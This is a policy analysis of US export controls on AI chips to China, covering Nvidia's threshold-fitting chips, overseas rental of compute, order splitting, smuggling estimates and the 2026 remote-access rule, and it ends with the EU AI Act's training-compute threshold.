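The American company Nvidia once had a near monopoly on AI chips in China, whereas the computer limits of the 1990s applied to a market with many manufacturers. Each time the US government tightened its limits on AI chips, Nvidia designed a new chip to fit under them.

### The 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that the first limits were meant to keep advanced computing from China's weapons designers, intelligence services and surveillance agencies. A chip needed a licence only if it crossed both a speed threshold of 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Connection speed matters because a large training run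 uses thousands of chips that constantly swap results, and slow connections leave them idle.

Nvidia therefore needed to reduce only one measure, and it chose connection speed. Its main AI chip at the time, the A100, exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s, and Nvidia cut this to 400 GB/s in the A800, the version for China. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's connection speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The A800 and H800 both kept their full processor speed for AI work, so the H800 had the same TPP as the H100, far above the speed threshold.

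Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and had to stop exporting it that October, after nearly seven months on the market, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That was long enough for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to obtain the chips. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The chips' slower connections were a minor obstacle, and its engineers could partly compensate with software. In the formula for net prevention, h was close to 1 for a buyer like this, so the 2022 rule did little to prevent the training it targeted.

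### The 2023 rule, line by line

A year later, BIS acknowledged that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. The new rule dropped connection speed as a test, according to the National Law Review (2023), and a score of 4,800 TPP was enough by itself to require a licence. The rule ended exports of the A800 and the H800.

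A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia had cut the design into quarters, each piece would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still have been 19.4. To get below 5.92, each quarter would have needed at least 669 square millimetres of silicon instead of 204. The density test therefore makes it expensive to split a fast chip into several slow ones.

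BIS added a band below the licence lines. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls it a "grey zone". An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping a chip in this band, and BIS could then restrict it. The band was a reasonable precaution against bunching, because BIS would learn of any chip designed to sit just under the licence lines.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was also below the band. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It is a cut-down H100 with the same area of silicon, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9.

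| Line in the 2023 rule | The H20's speed | The H20's density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence: TPP of 4,800 or more | 51% below | No test |
| Licence: TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Above | 51% below |
| Notification: TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | 1.3% below | Inside the band |
| Notification: TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Above | 9% below |

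At the H20's die size, the performance density limit of 3.2 would have allowed a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,600. The 2,400 TPP limit was therefore the stricter one for this chip, which reached almost 99% of it.

The notification band still roughly halved the top speed of chips Nvidia could sell without telling BIS. Without the band, a chip of the same size could have scored just under 4,800. But none of the four thresholds covered memory or connections between chips, so Nvidia could restore the fast connections it had removed a year earlier. The H20 exchanges data with other chips at 900 GB/s, 50% above the 2022 limit and more than twice the H800's rate.

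### What buyers of the H20 lost and kept

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processor speed, a severe loss for training. Matching the raw speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. At the Institute for Progress's figure of roughly $12,000 each, they would cost about $164 million. A large company could afford that, so the limit made training much more expensive but not impossible. The Institute for Progress thinks Tencent, a Chinese internet company, probably used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model.

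Inference, or running a finished model, is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rather than by arithmetic speed. To produce each word, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it does comparatively little arithmetic with each one. The H20 reads about 4,000 GB/s, around 19% more than the H100's 3,350. This fits an estimate cited by the Institute for Progress that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each weight several times per reading.

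If every lost H100 sale became one H20 sale, h would be about 0.15 for training, and the rule would have prevented 85% of the training use it targeted. For inference, h would be about 1.2, and the rule would have increased use by 20%. Most buyers do both, and the Institute for Progress cites a forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computation as training by 2026. At that ratio, work that takes 5.5 hours on an H100 (1 of training and 4.5 of inference) would take about 10.4 hours on an H20 (6.7 and 3.75), so the H20 is worth about half an H100.

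The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than it was in 2023. Developers now run models to generate training data and to attempt problems as part of their training, so fast inference helps build new models as well as operate old ones. The limits BIS set in 2023 were reasonable at the time, when inference was a small part of developing a frontier model, but they were outdated within about eighteen months.

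### The H20 from 2024 to 2025

Nvidia produced at least one million H20s in 2024, which would be worth at least $12 billion at $12,000 each. Nvidia's revenue from China in the financial year that covers most of 2024 was over $17 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025), so the H20 probably brought in most of it. For training, a million H20s are equivalent to about 150,000 H100s.

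By April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered some 1.3 million more H20s. The Institute for Progress warned that this was over six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI computing cluster, with 200,000 chips. That comparison is based only on the number of chips. Colossus used H100s, and 1.3 million H20s are about as fast as 200,000 H100s for training and nearly eight times as fast for inference.

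An exempt chip could still be restricted for some uses. A separate rule forbade exporting even less powerful chips to China for a "supercomputer", which it defined partly as a system capable of 200 million billion 32-bit operations a second. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed. To keep the whole order legal, the three companies would have had to spread it over nearly 500 separate clusters, which would make little commercial sense. The Institute for Progress therefore argued that the sales were probably illegal already. Shortly after the institute published this argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told the company much the same. The government now required a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

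The US government allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025. China's internet regulator then informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to suspend new H20 orders and summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, according to the Czech financial site Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*.

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the RTX 6000D. The US government was now limiting memory bandwidth too. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* puts the limit at 1,400 GB/s and the new chip at around 1,398, about a third of the H20's bandwidth. The 6000D also lacks Nvidia's fast connections between chips, so it is poorly suited to models too large for one card.

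Few buyers wanted the chip at first. It cost about $7,000, while smuggled gaming cards that did the same work better sold for half as much. In September 2025, China told its biggest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, so the weak demand may have been due as much to that instruction as to the chip's price and performance.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's processor with faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. This time the government changed its limits to fit the chip. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) set both limits for case-by-case review above the H200's figures.

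| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |

The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, is within half a percent of the speed limit, and the rule lists both chips as examples of what it covers.

The rule does guard strongly against chips designed to fall below the limit. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. For each chip, the total computing power an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, like the H20, has no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples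 from every shipment.

The total was still large. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips. Adding AMD's chip brought their estimate to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, compared with 390,000 that Chinese factories might produce in 2026, an average of two widely differing estimates. The total could reach 2.3 million if the government licensed every type of chip the rule covers.

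They also doubted that anyone could enforce the conditions. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not take factory capacity from American customers, but manufacturers of advanced chips and memory were already turning orders away. Chinese cloud companies had to keep military users off the chips, even though Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services.

Licensing records show that BIS approved 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. At least 300,000 of these were AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Based on Egan and Sanders's estimate of AMD's American sales, the cap would allow only about 30,000. Either AMD had sold far more than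 they estimated, or BIS approved more chips than the cap would let AMD ship. Approving more would not in itself breach the cap, because the cap applies to exports and the records list the chips as approved but not shipped.

### What Beijing let in

For most of 2026, China's restrictions were tighter than America's. In January, Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. By May, the US had allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none and buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports.

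Beijing then allowed limited imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong pending import approval.

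Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at $12,000 each, the price of the cheaper H20, that would buy only 200,000 chips. Most of the Hong Kong stock must therefore have gone unsold, or been sold in another quarter or through other channels. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

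Chinese companies turned back to the weaker chips. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card costs more than the RTX 6000D, at about $11,400, and performs much like it, yet similar buyers had largely ignored the RTX 6000D a year earlier. They ordered the new card because they had given up hope of getting anything better. In the switching condition, D therefore depends on what else a buyer can get.

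Nvidia told its partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of the cards they had asked for, and deliveries are due to start in early 2027, so for now factory capacity is limiting these sales more than any export rule. If the new card's memory is as fast as the 6000D's, an order of three million would have the combined memory bandwidth of about a million H20s, and a tenth of that order would match about 100,000.

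### Loophole or intended result?

The Institute for Progress describes Chinese firms as exploiting loopholes to get powerful American hardware. A defender of the limits could answer that Nvidia obeyed the law and that a threshold is supposed to make companies sell weaker products. Either description may be the fairer one, depending on the chip.

The critics are mostly right about the H800. It kept the processor speed that BIS was trying to deny China, and DeepSeek used it for the kind of training the rule was meant to hold back. The H20 is harder to judge. It complied with the 2023 limits and had 85% less processor speed than the banned chip, but its faster memory made it better than that chip for a growing share of its buyers' work. The RTX 6000D is a clearer case of a threshold producing a weaker product, because it reads memory more slowly than the H20 and is much worse at working in groups.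 Calling the H200 a loophole makes little sense, since the government chose to allow it by name.

There is some evidence that the limits hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies would probably not pay that much if legal chips served them just as well.

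Another reason given for selling weaker chips is that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors, as Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The argument has some support. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips fell, by Huang's account, from a near monopoly to almost nothing, while Huawei gained ground. BIS itself accepted in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the controls might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap.

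But Huawei's main difficulty has been making chips, not finding customers. Other export controls restrict its access to manufacturing equipment and fast memory. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that Huawei had parts for only about a million of its best AI chips, including parts obtained through shell companies in breach of US rules. As long as Chinese companies want far more chips than anyone will sell them, an extra American chip mostly adds to China's computing power, and Huawei can still sell everything it makes. American sales would slow Huawei down only if supply later caught up with demand and developers had by then grown too used to Nvidia's software to switch.

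An H20 uses as much silicon as an H100, and Nvidia could sell every chip it could make. The Institute for Progress argued that each H20 for China therefore took the place of a better chip for an American or allied buyer.

Beijing's conduct supports part of Huang's argument and undermines the rest. Chinese officials evidently believe that American chips would hold back their own industry, since they held up several hundred thousand of them in Hong Kong. But because they can refuse the chips, Washington can't keep China dependent on Nvidia just by permitting sales. Beijing can admit enough H200s to help its companies train models while reserving the inference market for Chinese manufacturers, which is roughly what it tried to do in 2026.

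## Small quantities, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power

Nvidia designed chips for China that were weaker than the ones the United States controlled. Chinese companies also found lawful, or at least arguably lawful, ways to use full-strength chips. They could buy them through a subsidiary in another country, or rent them. A January 2025 rule would also have let small enough orders through without a licence, which would have given buyers a reason to split large ones.

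### Splitting a large quantity into small ones

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Someone with $100,000 in cash who wants to avoid the report can split the money into eleven deposits of about $9,100 each, which lawyers call structuring. Banks add up the deposits they know one person has made in a day, so the depositor also has to spread them over several days or banks.

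In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report, which is called structuring. It is an offence even if the money is clean and each deposit would be lawful by itself. The best-known case involved Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 and bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now have to show only that a person knew about the report and meant to avoid it.

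The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), had a similar exception for low volumes of chips in its worldwide licence requirement. According to the National Law Review, each customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

At full 16-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about 69 days, but would need nearly two years for 10^26. The exception therefore allowed a buyer enough chips to train a serious model, but not a frontier one unless it split its order. A buyer who wanted 100,000 H100s in one year would have needed 59 nominal customers, and registering 59 companies costs very little compared with the chips.

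Using the chips for a large training run would have been harder, because the chips need to be close together and moving 59 separate orders into one building would have exposed the scheme. Scattered chips would have served nearly as well for running finished models, because each user's question can be handled separately. The export regulations also contain a general ban on acting with intent to evade them, which would probably have covered these fronts. But officials could enforce the ban only after discovering that the 59 buyers were really one.

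BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and removed the exception in November 2026, so nobody knows how many buyers would have split their orders.

### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

The US chip controls don't apply only to goods going to China. Since November 2023 they have also required a licence for exports to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese for this purpose. (For brevity, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places is a "restricted company" below.)

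The Diffusion Rule rewrote the licence requirements, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new version. According to Morrison Foerster, this left exporters unsure which parts of the earlier policy still applied. Some could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia was now an ordinary local buyer.

BIS closed the gap on 31 May 2026, after it had apparently been open for about a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance stating that the 2023 requirement remained in full force and covered subsidiaries outside China. An estimate that Chinese subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of chips while the gap was open comes from a single source, and Nvidia denied that its position on such sales had changed. The number is better treated as an allegation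 than as a measurement.

The evidence that Chinese companies wanted to own chips abroad is firmer. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives disclosure in November 2026 showed ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to ship 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. The two companies evidently thought they needed licences for these chips, which is slight evidence against the idea that Chinese companies could freely obtain chips through foreign subsidiaries.

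### Renting chips abroad

A company that could not buy a chip could still rent one. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS repeated the point in 2014. It reasoned that the customer receives the results of a calculation, while the hardware stays where it is.

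The opinion mattered little until the chip controls arrived. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose sharply in the ranking of importers of the most advanced American chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Demand had fallen in China and risen in nearby countries. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but the Review points out that smuggling was hardly necessary while a data centre in Malaysia could apparently rent them to Chinese customers legally.

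ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share was about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. In April, before it built a new model of China's supply, it had put the overall share at more than a third.

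About 94% of the overseas computing power at sites with likely Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to ChinaTalk's count of data on large data centres from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the rest is on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, at a site run by the American company Oracle.

Renting is a much closer substitute than the H20 was, because the customer gets the restricted chip itself. In the switching condition, D is close to zero for a company training a commercial model, though not quite zero, because the chips' owner can end the rental. ChinaTalk reports that in early November 2026, after American officials expressed concern, Oracle called off a deal to rent Tencent 100,000 chips for five years. A weapons laboratory would presumably hesitate to run secret work on a machine in another country. So h, the relative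 harm of the substitute, is probably close to 1 for commercial training and lower for the military uses that the controls were first written to prevent.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS decides applications case by case.

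By the National Law Review's count, it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s to exceed the threshold, compared with 758 H100s. Three racks of Nvidia's GB300 equipment, with 72 chips in each, come to about 11.7 million TPP, so a fourth would exceed the threshold. If the next racks are three times as fast, a single one will nearly reach it. BIS would then have to raise the threshold or license very small customers, the same choice officials faced in the 1990s as processors got faster.

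The Diffusion Rule's exception was more than twice as large as the new one, but the two thresholds apply to different quantities. The Diffusion Rule's threshold applied to what a customer received in a year, so a customer could have accumulated chips over several years. The new threshold applies to the computing power a data centre makes available, whenever the chips arrived.

The rule still applies after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, the rule treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. The rule also covers chips assembled into foreign-made servers.

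#### The customer's customers

Before the rule, an exporter had some reason not to ask who would use a data centre. Now it must find out how the centre checks its customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use until the exporter resolves the doubt.

The checks have to cover more than the company that signs the contract. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. Suppose a French company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and runs a chatbot on them for a Chinese retailer. The data centre has no Chinese customer, but on a literal reading of the rule its supplier may need a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New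 US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need for these checks.

A company could also try to escape the restrictions on paper by moving its headquarters or spinning off its AI business. The duty to look into indirect ownership and control is meant to expose this. But the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and law firms differ on what the two provisions together cover. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads them as covering any company that restricted persons own or control, while other firms describe only the headquarters test. A Singapore company with Chinese founders and a large Chinese minority shareholder could be covered or not, depending on the interpretation.

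#### The test of more than half

BIS also announced a new interpretation of its 2023 controls, which required a licence for chips that were "for" a restricted company. BIS now says this always included chips in a data centre where such a company was the only or main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

Because this test depends on a share, it lets a Chinese company rent far more chips in a large data centre than in a small one. A company that rents 51 chips in a centre of 100 is over the limit, while one that rents 49,000 in a centre of 100,000 is under it. An operator can therefore get below the limit by adding other customers, while the Chinese company keeps all its chips. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from companies that weren't Chinese, according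 to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under the older test alone, that requirement would have encouraged operators to let Chinese companies take up to 49% of their business.

The new threshold makes this strategy much less useful, since 49,000 chips are far more than 758. The older test still matters for small centres and past deals, but it may not be good law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of earlier arrangements contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has not become law, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. If BIS is right, many of the rentals in Johor openly broke the rules. If it is wrong, they were avoidance, and a court might also find that part of the new rule exceeds the agency's powers.

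### Does the threshold count data centres or customers?

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, not to the total size of the data centre. A centre with 100,000 chips can rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without crossing it, while a centre with 1,000 chips crosses it by renting 800 to such a company.

It is less clear whether the access of several restricted customers at one centre should be added together or each customer's access compared with the threshold separately. WilmerHale's description fits the first reading, because it refers to the access that covered companies receive at a centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a threshold for each restricted company and advises operators to keep a running total for every customer group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does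 not clearly settle the matter. The introduction to the rule doesn't settle it either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another.

The difference is large, as these invented cases show. All the chips are H100s.

| Arrangement | New threshold, customers added together | New threshold, each customer separately | Older test of more than half |
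|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company rents 800 of 2,000 chips | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Ten unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 chips each in a centre of 100,000 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| One Chinese company rents 600 of 1,000 chips | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| One Chinese company rents 700 of 2,000 chips in each of ten unconnected centres | No licence | No licence | No licence |

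An operator is probably safer assuming that its customers are counted together. Counting them separately would better fit the rule's aim of preventing advanced training, since ten unrelated companies with 500 chips each can't pool them into one large run. But it would reward a customer that could split itself into companies with no visible common parent, so operators would have to be good at spotting front companies.

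The last row of the table shows the simplest form of splitting. BIS anticipated a version of it by adding up computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning those whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones, so an operator can't avoid the limit by putting 700 chips in each of ten buildings and running them as one system.

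The case is different if the ten centres have ten different owners. The customer would have 7,000 H100s in total, which could perform 10^26 operations in about five and a half months if they worked together at full speed. But the connections between distant sites would slow training badly, although the chips could still run finished models. If the customer joined the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but no single operator would necessarily know. Each operator has to ask who its customers are, but the rule apparently doesn't require it to ask where else they rent. Banks are in much the same position when a depositor spreads deposits across ten of them, and Congress dealt with that by punishing the depositor.

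A centre that already provides restricted customers with a "significant volume" of computing power must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, not just have applied for one, if it wants to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant volume". BIS seems to mean the same 12 million TPP, but the lawyers who have examined the text can't be sure.

### Recommender systems, American owners and American soil

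The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be the largest remaining gap. It covers computing that a customer uses exclusively to "rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made.

DayOne runs the two largest of the Johor sites and receives 69% of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Recommender systems choose which video to show next, so ByteDance could honestly claim the exemption for part of the computing power it rents. But if customers could pass off half of the rented 1.2 million H100-equivalents as recommender capacity, 600,000 would escape the rule. Chris McGuire, a commentator quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that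 a broad reading would make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption in principle. A chip that ranks videos by day and trains a chatbot at night doesn't qualify. But someone would have to detect the training, and outsiders can't do that from the size of the building or its electricity bill. Some uses are also borderline. A company may use a language model to read posts so that it can rank them, and the same model could write posts if prompted.

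Two other provisions could restrict the exemption. Katten found that the rule's introduction elsewhere says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which contradicts the exemption. The exemption also seems to apply only to the new control, so if one Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre, the older test may still require a licence, even if the company only recommends videos.

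A narrower exclusion exempts companies with American owners from the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries where BIS thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass chips on. In return, the exporter must file monthly reports, which must include the parties and their parent companies, the product, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

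An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent computing power above the threshold to Chinese customers. This combination is fairly sensible, because the exclusion spares companies that American officials can easily investigate and the limit on use still binds them. But the exclusion also gives smugglers a reason to set up an American parent company. The monthly reports will help only if BIS compares them with the hardware in the data centres.

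The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can for now rent computing power in Virginia that it can no longer freely rent in Johor, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Before the rule came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that the big Chinese cloud companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts of capacity overseas by 2029. Even if all of that were in the United States, it would fill only about 7% of the 56 gigawatts that ChinaTalk expects American data centres to have by the end of 2026. American officials would at least find it easier to see who was renting there and to cut them off.

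### Rented chips and smuggled chips

Smuggling is the illegal alternative to all these routes, and estimates of its scale vary enormously. They are usually given in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's.

| Estimate | Period | Range | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, number of chips | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Not given here |
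| CNAS, share of China's training capacity | Before the April 2025 limit on the H20 | 1% to 40% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 660,000 |

The first row comes from Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* and the second from CNAS (2025). Both report work by the Center for a New American Security. The third row, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is the best supported. Indictments and investigative reports document diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, which is close to the bottom of Epoch's range. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling.

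Renting and smuggling were probably of similar size at the end of 2025. Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling at that date is 660,000 H100-equivalents. The rental figure of 1.2 million is for October 2026, and by ChinaTalk's count the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 between January and October of that year. Subtracting those leaves roughly 500,000 rented at the end of 2025, although this is a rough estimate because the tracked sites aren't the whole rental market. Nobody has published a comparable figure for smuggling in 2026.

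The categories may also overlap. Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation in the United States and was at one point due to rent a large amount of capacity in Malaysia. If a front company buys chips on false pretences and a Chinese customer uses them over the internet, one researcher might count them as diverted and another as rented.

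### Whether closing one route enlarged another

The growth of renting after 2022 is the clearest case of displacement in the history of the chip controls. Chinese companies lost the right to buy the restricted chips, and developers soon built data centres for them in nearby countries. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Chinese internet companies have customers in Southeast Asia and would have rented some capacity there anyway, and data centres were multiplying everywhere. Comparing Johor with a similar place that had no Chinese tenants might separate the effect of the controls from this other growth, but no such study exists.

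The effects of later closures are less clear. CNAS expected smuggling to supply a larger share of China's new computing power after the April 2025 restriction on the H20. Epoch's higher estimate for the end of that year fits this, but the ranges are so wide that smuggling could equally have grown at its old pace. Rented capacity grew quickly in 2026, both before and after BIS closed the subsidiary route in May. But large data centres take many months to build, so most of what opened by October must have been planned before the guidance came out.

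The November rule's effects are still to come, because existing operators have until February to comply. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing by just over a month by the end of 2028. The headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore corresponds to stopping about half. The estimate covers computing power but not the quality of AI models, which Chinese companies can also improve by learning from American ones.

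Suppose the rule stopped 80% of the rented 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 960,000, and smuggling grew by 300,000 in response. The net reduction would be 660,000, or 69% of the amount stopped. To cancel the gain, smugglers would have to bring in another 960,000, nearly one and a half times Epoch's middle estimate for everything they had moved by the end of 2025. They are unlikely to manage that quickly. Legal substitutes are the greater danger, because a customer in Johor could relabel its chips as capacity for recommender systems or move to Virginia without hiding any servers.

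In the same rule, BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to have their own advanced chips made at foreign factories. Closing several gaps at once leaves buyers fewer alternatives than restricting methamphetamine ingredients one at a time did. However, nobody will be able to tell which closure caused any resulting change.

The new reports on customers and recommender systems should give the government its first systematic view of who rents what computing power. They won't reveal smuggled chips, and they depend on operators answering truthfully. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts whether it will.

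## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

The chip and rental rules restrict who can get hardware. The developer laws of the European Union, California and New York start to matter when a company trains a model on that hardware. A developer that stays below their thresholds avoids tests, paperwork and publicity, and can still sell the model.

### What the European Union counts

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The presumption is a proxy for a broader legal criterion, which is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold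 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H a chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed it achieves. In one of the guidelines' examples, 370,000 H100-hours at half the chips' peak speed yield about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^25 would take 5.6 million H100-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $11 million.

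The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP on 17 trillion tokens, just above it. A developer can therefore calculate before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, and can change the result by modestly adjusting the amount of training text.

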